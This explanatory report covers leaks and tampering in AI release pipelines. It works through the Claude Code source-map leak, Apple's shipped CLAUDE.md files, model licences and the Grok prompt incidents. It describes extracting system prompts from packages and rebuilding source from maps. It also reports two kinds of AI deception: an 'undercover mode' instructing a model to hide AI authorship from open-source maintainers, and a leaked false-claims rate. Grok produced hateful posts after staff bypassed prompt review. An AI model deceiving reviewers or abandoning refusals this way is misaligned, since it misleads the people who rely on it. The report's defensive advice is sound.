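# System prompts, model weights and agent code in the software supply chain: leaks, data exposure and licence risks

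## What an AI release contains and how it reaches users

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant reaches its users as a set of files. Programmers keep those files in a shared store called a repository, automated tools build and package them, and a public download service or a cloud host distributes them. The software supply chain is this route plus the outside components added to the product along the way. An artifact is any file or bundle that a build process produces or passes on, such as a package, a file of model weights or a text file containing a prompt. A pipeline is the series of automated steps that build, test, package and publish software or models.

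In ordinary software, the code determines most of what the program does. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on which model it calls, which instructions the model gets and which settings limit it. *Supply Chain, Provenance, and Approved Artifacts* (2026), a chapter of an online book on running agent systems, therefore argues that code, model and prompt each need their own chain of trust. A team may know where its code came from but not who last changed its prompt.

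### From the repository to the user

Heron is a hypothetical coding agent that a small company sells to other companies. When a customer types a request, Heron reads the customer's code, edits it and runs the tests. The company's developers keep Heron's own code and system prompt in a private repository.

A language model by itself only produces text. The agent logic is the code around it that gives it tools, permissions, memory and a loop of actions. The program sends the model a request, and the model answers with an action, such as running a command. The program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and asks again, until the task is done or a limit stops it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and uses the word "harness" for everything in an agent apart from the model. It identifies the same seven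 parts in every agent: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to extend the agent. The smallest agent covers all seven in roughly 100 lines, inside a codebase of about 5,000, while OpenAI's Codex runs to about 1.1 million lines. Most of the extra code is for safety, user experience and extensions, and does little for the agent's scores on coding tests, so a competitor who obtained it would learn more about the product than about how to make a more capable agent.

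The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's words. It is small enough to fit in an email. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions inside such prompts, measured three: 1,490 lines and 78,000 characters for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 lines and 22,000 characters for Codex, and 245 lines and 27,000 characters for Google's Gemini CLI. The Claude Code figure is already out of date. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut over 80% of that prompt for its newer models "with no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

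While these files are in the repository, only Heron's staff and build system can read them. The repository keeps its history, though, so a password that someone deletes from the current version stays readable in an older one.

Next the pipeline builds the product. For a program written in JavaScript this usually means bundling hundreds of source files into a few, stripping the comments and shortening the names. The result is tedious to read, but it isn't secret, and the prompt comes through whole, because the program has to send it to the model word for word. That is how *Arbiter* could extract Claude Code's prompt from the package that Anthropic publishes. (Codex's prompt needed no extracting, as it lies in a public repository as plain text. Gemini CLI has no single prompt file at all: its code assembles the text at run time, depending on which features are on.)

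A company that wants to keep its prompt off customers' machines has to store it on its own server and add it there. Chat services do this, though some publish part of the text. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model. Some chats with web search turned off use that version. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the page, it replied that blocks for particular features and tools follow the core prompt and that Anthropic does not publish them. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the limits stated on Anthropic's page.

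Heron's package then goes to a registry, a public service from which people download packages or models. The registry npm serves JavaScript packages, and Hugging Face serves models. Anyone can now download Heron and inspect its contents, and withdrawing it is hard. npm lets a publisher withdraw a newly created package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Any agent with real customers will fail to meet these conditions. The publisher can still deprecate the package, which attaches a warning but leaves it available. Even withdrawal doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

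Once a customer installs Heron, information flows the other way too. Each request Heron sends contains the system prompt, the customer's words and whatever parts of the customer's code the task needs. It may also contain an instruction file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an agent reads as guidance. The customer's developers usually write this file. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found median lengths between about 335 and 535 words, depending on the tool. The files contain build commands, test procedures and notes on architecture, but only 14.8% mention security.

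All this goes to an inference provider, a company that runs a model and answers requests. Requests sometimes pass through a router, which forwards them to the provider. The provider's machines have to process the text in readable form to answer it. The provider's logging and the contract determine whether a copy remains, and the customer cannot check this directly.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the largest part of a release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, or parameters, and take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about twenty million times the size of the Claude Code prompt that *Arbiter* measured, and would take three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same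 number of parameters and uses about 104 billion of them in any one computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Heron's makers and customers can hold the model's weights if Heron uses an open-weight model like Kimi K3, which anyone can download, but not if it uses a closed model. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the router OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release. If Moonshot deleted its files from Hugging Face, those providers' copies would still work.

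### Prompts behave like code

Changing a sentence in Heron's system prompt changes what Heron does for every customer who gets the new version. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, reports the effect of adding a sentence that tells the model it is "the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase". On small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% of runs with it.

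The effect can also be accidental. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make a wordy new model terser. It told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse, so engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They took the line out on April 20. The drop was small, and Anthropic also found two other causes, a changed default setting and a caching bug, but the fault had still got through the company's testing. Programmers can often spot a bug by reading the code, and compilers reject some mistakes outright, but nobody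 could have known from reading this line that it would make the models perform worse. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change, and has built tools to make those changes easier to review.

Many teams probably control their prompts less strictly than this. *Supply Chain, Provenance, and Approved Artifacts* claims, without measurements, that teams often treat prompt changes as "living text" and can't say who changed a prompt or which tests covered it. Public repositories provide some harder evidence. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) found that developers change prompts mainly while adding new features, and less often for maintenance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that instruction files grow like configuration, through frequent small additions.

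Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found a somewhat different pattern in a sample of 1,000 repositories, where 40.4% of the instruction files whose history they analysed had only one recorded modification. Sampling may explain the difference, since half of their repositories came from the less popular end of the range. They also compared 386 pairs of matching sections in repositories with instruction files for more than one tool, and 16.1% of the pairs gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an open-source location tracker, one file tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while the other requires a competing tool, Biome. Two agents working on the same code would follow different rules, and the conflict would not cause any build step to fail.

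### Weights cannot be read or compared line by line

When a developer edits a prompt, a standard tool shows the old line next to the new one, and a colleague can judge the change. This doesn't work for weights, because a single parameter has no meaning of its own; the model's knowledge and behaviour are spread over very many of them. If someone trains Kimi K3 a little further, a comparison of the two files may show that billions of numbers have shifted slightly, but not whether the model got better at French or learned to insert a security hole when a certain phrase appears in its input. Statistical comparison can suggest that one model descends from another. To find out what a model does, people have to run it, and they can only test the inputs they think of.

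A model release also contains the other files that the model needs to run. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists them: the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), vocabulary and configuration files, and the code that runs the model. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 turn on an option called "trust remote code", which lets Python code from the model's repository run on the downloader's machine. The sample code on Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* page downloads a system prompt file from Hugging Face.

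### How releases fail

The simplest failure is a leaked artifact. Heron's pipeline might include the original source code in the public package by mistake, as happened to Anthropic with Claude Code in March 2026, or someone with legitimate access to model weights might pass them on.

A different failure is that data gets out with or through an artifact. A developer may leave a password in a public artifact, or include a link that gives access to more storage than anyone intended. Heron can also work exactly as designed and send a customer's code to a provider, which keeps it. The people harmed are often not the ones who made the mistake.

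An artifact can also carry someone else's licence terms, even when nothing has leaked and nobody has broken in. Heron's makers may build on weights whose licence has a requirement they overlooked, or their agent may write code that closely matches someone else's licensed program.

The weak points that let a company's internal material leak to outsiders can also let an outsider tamper with a product by adding something that then reaches its users. Someone who steals a key to Heron's repository can copy the system prompt and, if the key permits changes, add a sentence to it. Heron's makers can't reverse a leak, but they can replace a tampered version with a clean one, although customers who don't update will keep running the tampered version.

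### Licences

Software and model licences fall roughly into three groups. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the notices; the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists that model under Apache 2.0. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require derived software to be shared under the same licence, usually once someone distributes it. Restricted model licences publish the weights but attach conditions that depend on who the user is or what the user does. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement if its group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months. It also requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3"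 prominently. Heron, an end-user product with the model built into it, would not need the separate agreement but could have to display the name if it grew large enough. The licence of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires anyone who uses its materials to train or improve a model and then distributes the result to start that model's name with "MiniMax". All these terms are in a text file beside the weights, and users can load the weights without reading it.

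### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of 1.56 terabytes of weights by comparing 64 characters. OWASP advises developers to record the hashes of approved weights after training and to compare them before deployment. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed next to it.

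To sign a file, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key issued the file and that it has not changed since. A model's signature has to cover the whole set of files, because a change to the configuration or the loading code can do as much harm as a change to the weights. A separate record, the bill of materials, lists what went into the release. A valid signature does not show that the contents are safe or that the publisher meant to include them, since a pipeline will also sign a package that contains a password.

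## Claude Code and Apple Support: agent code and instructions shipped by mistake

Early on March 31, 2026, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, noticed that the latest version of Claude Code included its own source code. Version 2.1.88 of Anthropic's npm package contained a 59.8 MB source map named cli.js.map, a debugging file that links compressed program code to its original source. From it, people recovered about 1,900 files containing some 512,000 lines of TypeScript, an extended form of JavaScript.

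Some accounts date the release to March 30 and others to March 31. Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* takes the earlier date from Anthropic's changelog. VentureBeat (2026) wrote that the package went live on the morning of March 31, and timed Shou's post on X at 4:23 am in New York. That was 1:23 am in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so a package released there late on March 30 would have been dated March 31 in New York or London.

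### How a source map gives the source back

Once a bundler has compressed a program, its error reports are nearly useless to the people who have to fix it, since a crash at line 1, column 48,210 of cli.js could be anywhere. With a source map, a debugging tool can translate that position into, say, line 88 of permissions.ts. A map for Heron might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "cli.js",
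  "sources": ["../src/permissions.ts", "../src/prompt.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Ask before deleting anything ...", "..."],
  "mappings": "AAAA,SAASA,EAAE ..."
}
```

The `sources` field lists the paths of the original files, and `mappings` is an encoded string that matches positions in cli.js to positions in those files. The severity of a leak depends mostly on the optional `sourcesContent` field. If the build tool fills it in, this field holds the full text of each file, including every comment and variable name, in the same order as the paths. Without it, an outsider learns what the files are called and how they fit together, but would have to find their contents elsewhere.

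Recovering source code from a source map that includes the original text takes no decryption and little skill. *Claude Code 2.1.88 Source Restored*, by the GitHub user ukgorclawbot-stack (2026), gives the whole method. One command downloads the package from npm, and a second unpacks it. A short script then matches each path in `sources` with its text in `sourcesContent` and saves the text at that path, creating folders as needed. For Claude Code, the script saved 4,756 files. About 1,900 were Anthropic's own, and the rest came from outside libraries that the agent uses.

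### The cause

Journalists and bloggers disagreed about where the source code was stored. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the debugging file, a source map, pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* gives the same account and identifies the storage service as Cloudflare R2. Sharma (2026), in *Claude Code's 59.8 MB Source Map Leak*, says the files were in the source map itself, in its `sourcesContent` field.

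The reconstructions support Sharma's account. ukgorclawbot-stack found text in all 4,756 entries, and jiji262, another GitHub user, extracted the same number from the same file. ukgorclawbot-stack also compared the result with a copy posted by someone else, and the 1,902 source files in both had identical hashes. Anyone with only the npm package could rebuild the source, whether or not an archive existed.

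The archive may have been Shou's. Penligent traces its address, on Cloudflare's r2.dev domain, to social media posts, and an r2.dev address identifies Cloudflare as the host but not the customer who uploaded the file. VentureBeat mentions a download link in Shou's post, and *Inside Claude Code* reports that Shou decoded the map and published the files. Reporters could easily have mistaken Shou's link for one in the map. If they did, Anthropic made one fewer mistake than they reported, because an archive on its own storage would have leaked only if somebody had also made that storage public.

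Bun, the Anthropic-owned tool used to bundle Claude Code, was also blamed for the leak, but the fault cited is in a part of Bun that isn't used to build Claude Code. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* ties the leak to issue 28001 in Bun's public tracker, which caused source maps to appear even when a developer had asked for a production version. The fix that Bun (2026) drafted concerns the "frontend development server", which serves web pages to a browser while a programmer works on them. Claude Code runs in a terminal, and its package is built without that server. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, made this point too, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, also ruled Bun out.

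InfoQ and Trend Micro, a security company, write that Bun generates source maps by default, which would explain why the map existed. A team may want a map for debugging, and it does no harm if it isn't published. The failure came at the packaging step. npm packs everything in a project's folder, with a few standard exceptions, unless the developers limit what it includes. They can list what to leave out in a file called .npmignore, or list what to include in the `files` field of the package's settings. Trend Micro reports that Claude Code's .npmignore had no rule for files ending in .map. AkitaOnRails is less sure, and allows that somebody may instead have forgotten to turn off source maps in the build. Excluding .map files from the package or turning off source maps would have prevented the leak.

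Cherny described a problem with the process but didn't name a setting. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* takes its title from his post, which also said the team had already made some improvements to the automation. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, said that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. That is not very reassuring, because it would mean the normal safeguards were in place and failed to stop a 59.8 MB debugging file.

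### What the package gave away

The files contained Claude Code's agent logic, including the text it assembles into prompts. InfoQ describes roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission rules, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages calls to the model. VentureBeat mentions more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands before the agent runs them.

Some of the code was for features that Anthropic had not released. Programmers often keep such code behind feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, and AkitaOnRails reports 44 of them. One flag, KAIROS, controls an assistant that stays active in the background and decides at regular intervals whether to do something unasked. The assistant postpones any action that would hold up the user for more than 15 seconds. Another flag, ULTRAPLAN, lets Claude Code hand a planning task to a remote session for up to 30 minutes. The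 code also included a virtual pet for the terminal, with 18 species and eight kinds of hat.

The programmers' comments also recorded how well the model and the agent were working. According to VentureBeat, one set of notes gives a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. AkitaOnRails quotes another comment, which records that 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row to shorten their own history, wasting about 250,000 calls to the model per day.

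The Claude Code source included an "undercover mode", a find that embarrassed Anthropic. When the company's employees use Claude Code on public software projects, this mode instructs the model to keep internal codenames and project names out of its public messages and never to mention that the author is an AI. Keeping codenames secret is ordinary caution, but the second rule means that volunteers who maintain a project may review a contribution without knowing that an AI wrote it.

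Anthropic told reporters that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan adds that the Claude models' weights did not leak either. There is good reason to believe all of this. The models run on servers, so the program that customers install does not need to contain their weights, and Penligent found only source code in the public copies. Anyone with the source could, in principle, easily check the statement about credentials, because a source map reveals a password only if a programmer has typed it into the source, and thousands of people were reading this source within hours.

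Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and that the company then took it down. By March, someone had turned extracted code into a project called OpenAGI, which worked without Claude Code's login. Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a takedown notice about the project. Axios counts the 2026 leak as the second of its kind. InfoQ calls it "reportedly" the third, and says Anthropic withdrew more than one version in 2025 for the same reason.

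Five days earlier, on March 26, Fortune had reported that Anthropic left close to 3,000 files in a publicly accessible data store, including a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, an unannounced model that the company considered a cybersecurity risk. That leak did not involve npm or source maps, but the two leaks overlap in content. Capybara was another name for the model in the draft post, and outsiders found further evidence in the source code that Anthropic was preparing to release it.

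### Copies, takedowns and rewrites

Anthropic pulled version 2.1.88 from npm the same day, but a user called nirholas had already posted the code on GitHub and others were making forks. A fork is a personal copy of a repository that stays linked to the original, and GitHub treats the original and all its forks as one network.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets a copyright holder send a website a notice asking it to remove infringing copies, without going to court first. According to its guide to these notices, GitHub doesn't automatically disable a repository's forks when it disables the repository. A complainant who wants the forks removed too must look into them and say so. Anthropic claimed in its notice that "all or most of the forks" infringed its copyright to the same extent as the original, and GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories.

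Many of those repositories contained no leaked code. Live in the Future reports that the takedown included forks of Claude Code's public repository, which Anthropic maintains and invites people to copy. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a fork by a developer known as Theo that contained only a proposed edit to a skill, a kind of instruction file. Cherny called the wide takedown "not intentional", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except nirholas's repository and 96 forks that it had listed by address. This withdrew about 8,000 of the 8,100 removals and left 97, or 1.2%, in place.

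Some headlines overstated the number of notices. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts one notice per repository, but the GitHub record that AkitaOnRails describes shows a single notice, which one sentence about forks extended to the whole network. Jenkins also cites GitHub's totals for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each. The Claude Code notice briefly disabled about a sixth as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined. Anthropic had used the same sentence in its OpenAGI notice a year earlier, but that network was too small for it to do much damage. Anthropic listed 11 forks, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories, including the original.

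A takedown notice also presupposes that the sender owns a copyright, and Jenkins thinks it's uncertain whether Anthropic owns one in Claude Code. Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of the code. US courts and the US Copyright Office have so far required a human author, so Anthropic's claim may depend on how much of the work its programmers shaped. GitHub doesn't settle such questions before it disables a repository.

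While the direct copies were disappearing, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python and published it as Claw-Code. Work on a Rust version followed. According to a report on Slashdot, a programmer, evidently Jin, explained on GitHub that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. By April 2, AkitaOnRails found, Claw-Code had 142,829 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 101,510 forks, making it far bigger than the network Anthropic had tried to remove. It was still online at the end of April, when Jenkins wrote about it.

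Claw-Code is a rewrite by someone who had the original code. Software companies that want to imitate a rival's product safely use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original code builds a new program from the description. AkitaOnRails reports that Claw-Code's developer admits in the readme to studying the leaked code directly and mentions a check of the rewrite against a local copy. Nobody has yet tested in court whether an AI-assisted rewrite like this escapes the original's copyright. In practice, the rewrite made enforcement harder for Anthropic, which could identify a direct copy in seconds but would have had to argue about which parts of Claw-Code's Python were too close to the original TypeScript.

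### How much harm the leak did

Many programmers thought the reaction was overdone. "Anyone who really wanted that already had it," wrote one commenter quoted by InfoQ, noting that the prompts were in the program as plain text and the rest was available in compressed form. This is partly right, since *Arbiter* had extracted Claude Code's system prompt from the published package without any leak, and other developers had reverse-engineered parts of the program. In an interview cited by Live in the Future, Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, called the incident "more embarrassing than detrimental", since Anthropic had lost neither weights nor training data.

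The compressed code is still a poor substitute for the original. A line in Heron's package might read `if(a.k&&!b.r)return q(b)`, where the source might have `if (command.deletesFiles && !session.userApproved) return askUser(session)` under a comment explaining which bug made the check necessary. A patient person or a good language model can work out what the first line means, but doing this for half a million lines is much harder. Nobody can recover the comment from the package, because the bundler removed it.

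The source map exposed code for unreleased features that was missing from the published program, so the commenter's argument doesn't hold for those features. AkitaOnRails reports that when Anthropic builds the program for customers, the flags for these features are set to false, and the bundler deletes the code behind them because it can never run. A source map keeps the original files as the programmers wrote them. People who had studied the published program could not have found KAIROS's code there, but after March 31 they could read it. Axios similarly judged that outsiders had already reverse-engineered Claude Code and that the roadmap was the new information. Even if Anthropic changes its code, competitors will still know which products it is planning.

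It is harder to say how much rivals gained from the rest. VentureBeat called the code a "literal blueprint" for an AI agent and wrote of a boost worth $2.5 billion, but that figure is Claude Code's yearly revenue, not a measure of what competitors received. The code for OpenAI's Codex, a direct rival, had long been public. And if Barbaste and colleagues are right that most of the code in a large agent does little for its scores on coding tests, copying that code won't make a weak agent strong. It may still save a small company months of work on permissions, memory and the many ways a shell command can go wrong.

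The risk to users comes from attackers who read the leaked code. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's machine, so users' safety depends heavily on when it asks for permission. Penligent lists five earlier security flaws in Claude Code and its companion plug-ins, all since repaired. One flaw let a malicious repository change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. The program would then send a request there, possibly with the user's secret key, before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Attackers can now look up the order of such steps in the source, whereas earlier attackers had to experiment. But people found all five flaws before the 2026 leak, so secrecy had been a weak defence, and honest researchers can now search for flaws faster too. VentureBeat warned on the day of the leak that attackers could design repositories to trick Claude Code, but it reported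 no actual attack.

An unrelated attack on the same day put users in more immediate danger. Between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on March 31, npm served two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. They contained a program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. InfoQ and VentureBeat both warned that people who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm in those three hours might have received one of these versions, because Claude Code depends on axios. Some reports confused the attack with the leak of Anthropic's source code, which doesn't infect anyone's computer.

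The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also listed the leak in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), gives the harm as a violation of intellectual property, which would make Anthropic the injured party. The explanation in the entry is labelled as AI-generated.

### Apple Support 5.13

A month later Apple made a much smaller mistake of the same kind in version 5.13 of Apple Support, its customer help app, released on April 30, 2026. The developer Aaron Perris unpacked the app and found two files named CLAUDE.md, according to *Apple’s App Leaks Claude.md* by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. Perris posted screenshots, and Apple shipped a corrected version within hours (AI Beat, 2026).

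The evidence for the Apple case is thinner than for Claude Code, where anyone could download the package and check. It consists of Perris's screenshots and reports about them on blogs and smaller news sites. The most established of these sites is probably BeInCrypto, which mainly covers cryptocurrency. The text of its article, *Apple Is Using Claude Inside the Company Workflow, Leaked Documents Show*, is more cautious than the headline. It says that Apple "reportedly" shipped the files, and that this hints the company "may" be using Claude internally. The accounts agree on the app, the version and who found the files.

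Claude Code reads such instruction files at the start of each session, and one of the two files described SAComponents, which is internal to Apple. The files suggest that some of Apple's developers were using Claude Code on this app, but they don't show that the app's own features run on Claude. Apple had already built Claude into Xcode, the software people use to write iPhone apps, so its developers' use of Claude Code is not very surprising.

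Bob (2026), in *Apple Accidentally Shipped CLAUDE.md Files in the Support App*, described the episode as both a "nothingburger" and "a big deal". "Nothingburger" seems a fair description of the damage, since none of these accounts describes a leaked password or a harmed customer. The case is interesting because the files served no purpose on a phone. Claude Code has to include its prompt, but an iPhone app never reads CLAUDE.md, which is read only by the coding agent on the developer's machine. The notes that developers leave in the file for the agent would also interest a curious outsider.

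The reports give no technical cause, but the build tool probably copied the file into the app automatically. When a developer builds an app, the tool compiles the code and copies other files from the project, such as pictures and text, into the finished app. If a CLAUDE.md file is in a folder that the tool copies, the tool includes it unless a rule excludes it. Claude Code was released in early 2025, so any exclusion rules written before then would not have mentioned its files.

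### Allow-lists and a check of the finished package

Heron's developers could run into both problems. Suppose they start with a deny-list, using an .npmignore file to exclude the source folder `src/`, the `tests/` folder and a file of passwords called `.env`. This works until February, when an engineer turns on source maps to track down a bug and the bundler writes cli.js.map into the `dist/` folder, next to the program. No rule covers that file, so npm packs it. The team notices and adds a rule for .map files, but in May somebody adds a CLAUDE.md file to the project, and npm packs that too. A deny-list lets each new kind of file through until someone adds a rule for it.

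An allow-list, unlike a deny-list, leaves files out by default. The developers write `"files": ["dist/cli.js"]` in the package's settings, and npm packs only that file and a few that it always includes, such as the readme and the licence. The table shows what happens to each file under the original deny-list and the allow-list. Its last row is a new part of the program that Heron needs in order to run.

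| File in Heron's project | Deny-list (`src/`, `tests/`, `.env`) | Allow-list (`dist/cli.js`) |
|---|---|---|
| `dist/cli.js` | ships | ships |
| `src/permissions.ts` | stays out | stays out |
| `dist/cli.js.map`, new in February | ships | stays out |
| `CLAUDE.md`, new in May | ships | stays out |
| `dist/worker.js`, new in June and needed | ships | stays out, and Heron crashes |

An allow-list can also fail, as the last row shows, but people notice when it does. Heron crashes the first time someone tests the package, and a developer adds the missing file. When a deny-list fails to exclude a source map, the program runs normally and every test passes.

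The allow-list has to be narrow, however. Many projects allow the whole `dist` folder, so a source map in that folder, such as `cli.js.map`, still ships. (In Claude Code's package, the map was in the same folder as `cli.js`.) Some bundlers can also write the source map into the program file itself, as a long encoded comment at the end. An allow-list of file names doesn't prevent this, because the program file has to be on the list.

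For that reason the pipeline should also examine the finished package. The command `npm pack --dry-run`, which InfoQ recommends, lists the files a release would contain, and NodeSource estimates that looking through a package takes about ten seconds. Heron's pipeline can do this automatically. It builds the real package, unpacks it and compares the files with an approved list. Then it searches their contents for `sourcesContent` and encoded maps, and compares the total size with that of the previous release. If any check fails, it stops the release. It must then publish the same archive it checked, because a fresh build might differ.

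AkitaOnRails and NodeSource want a person to review each package as well. Cherny traced the fault at Anthropic to a step that people did by hand, which suggests avoiding another manual step. That is probably the better approach for a product with frequent releases, because a reviewer who has seen the same harmless list of files fifty times won't read it closely the next time. A person is more useful when the automatic check has stopped a release and someone must decide whether the new file belongs in the package.

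Heron's developers can keep using source maps without publishing them. Penligent cites the documentation of Sentry, a service that collects error reports, which recommends uploading the maps directly to Sentry. Programmers can then still trace a crash to the right line. Apple's developers can likewise keep CLAUDE.md in their repository. Perris found the two files by unpacking the app, and Apple's pipeline could unpack each build and check for such files before release.

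## Grok's system prompt: who may change it and whether it should be secret

Unlike Claude Code's prompt, which reaches customers inside a package, a chatbot's prompt usually stays on the company's server, where an edit can take effect for every user at once. Twice in 2025, such an edit went badly wrong for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The mistakes were public because Grok replies on the social network X when a user tags it in a post.

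### The edit of May 14

On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok on X for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok's answer brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports dozens of replies on the subject that day, some to unrelated posts.

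xAI explained the next day that somebody had changed the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time. In the words that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". That instruction went to the model with every request, even when the question was about baseball.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had "circumvented" it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Review was apparently a rule that staff were supposed to follow, and at least one person had enough access to ignore it. xAI didn't say what happened to those responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

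The company had already had a warning in February, when an unauthorised change made Grok censor some political material, but such changes were still possible three months later. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, apparently about the February episode, that an employee had pushed a prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

xAI now made three promises, which Cheddar reports. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And a monitoring team would respond to incidents around the clock.

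### The outdated instructions of July

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a software update, in an account that *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, the company changed code that runs before the Grok bot. The new code added a set of old instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, to the model's input. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 pm the next day, about 16 hours later.

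To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and compared the results, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. They blamed three lines, none of which mentions Jews or Hitler. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI found that in a thread full of extremists, Grok put matching their tone ahead of refusing hateful requests.

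xAI writes that before it releases changes to the bot, it tests the model by itself and then the model together with the bot's prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. Either the July update skipped those tests or it passed them. The first seems likelier, since a change to upstream code looks like plumbing and not like a change to Grok's character, but xAI doesn't say.

Outsiders had suspected a different change, which xAI made to its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connects that line with the posts that followed, and Willison also guessed at first that it was to blame. Both explanations could be right, since the old instructions could have worsened the new line's effect. Nobody outside xAI can repeat the experiments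 that led the company to identify the three lines.

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that any prompt could be the whole explanation, because a small change of wording doesn't make other companies' models express Nazi views. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model and pointed out that its other Grok services were unaffected. The fact that they were unaffected is good evidence that the instructions triggered the posts, but it doesn't explain why three rather mild sentences led the model to go so far.

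### Versions, review and rollback

In its guidance on threats during development, OWASP recommends treating system prompts as assets that shape a model's behaviour. A company should keep them under version control, restrict access to them and have different people write, review and deploy each change. It should test each change in stages, including with hostile inputs, and check at run time that the live prompt matches the approved one.

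Separating the jobs would have stopped the May edit if software had enforced the separation. If Heron's server accepts prompts only from the pipeline, and the pipeline accepts only changes that a second person has approved, an employee who dislikes the rule can't edit the live prompt directly.

Review might not have helped in July. The old instructions were already somewhere in the code and the update only brought them back into use, so several people could have reviewed it and seen nothing about prompts. Comparing the old and new versions of the main prompt file might have shown no difference.

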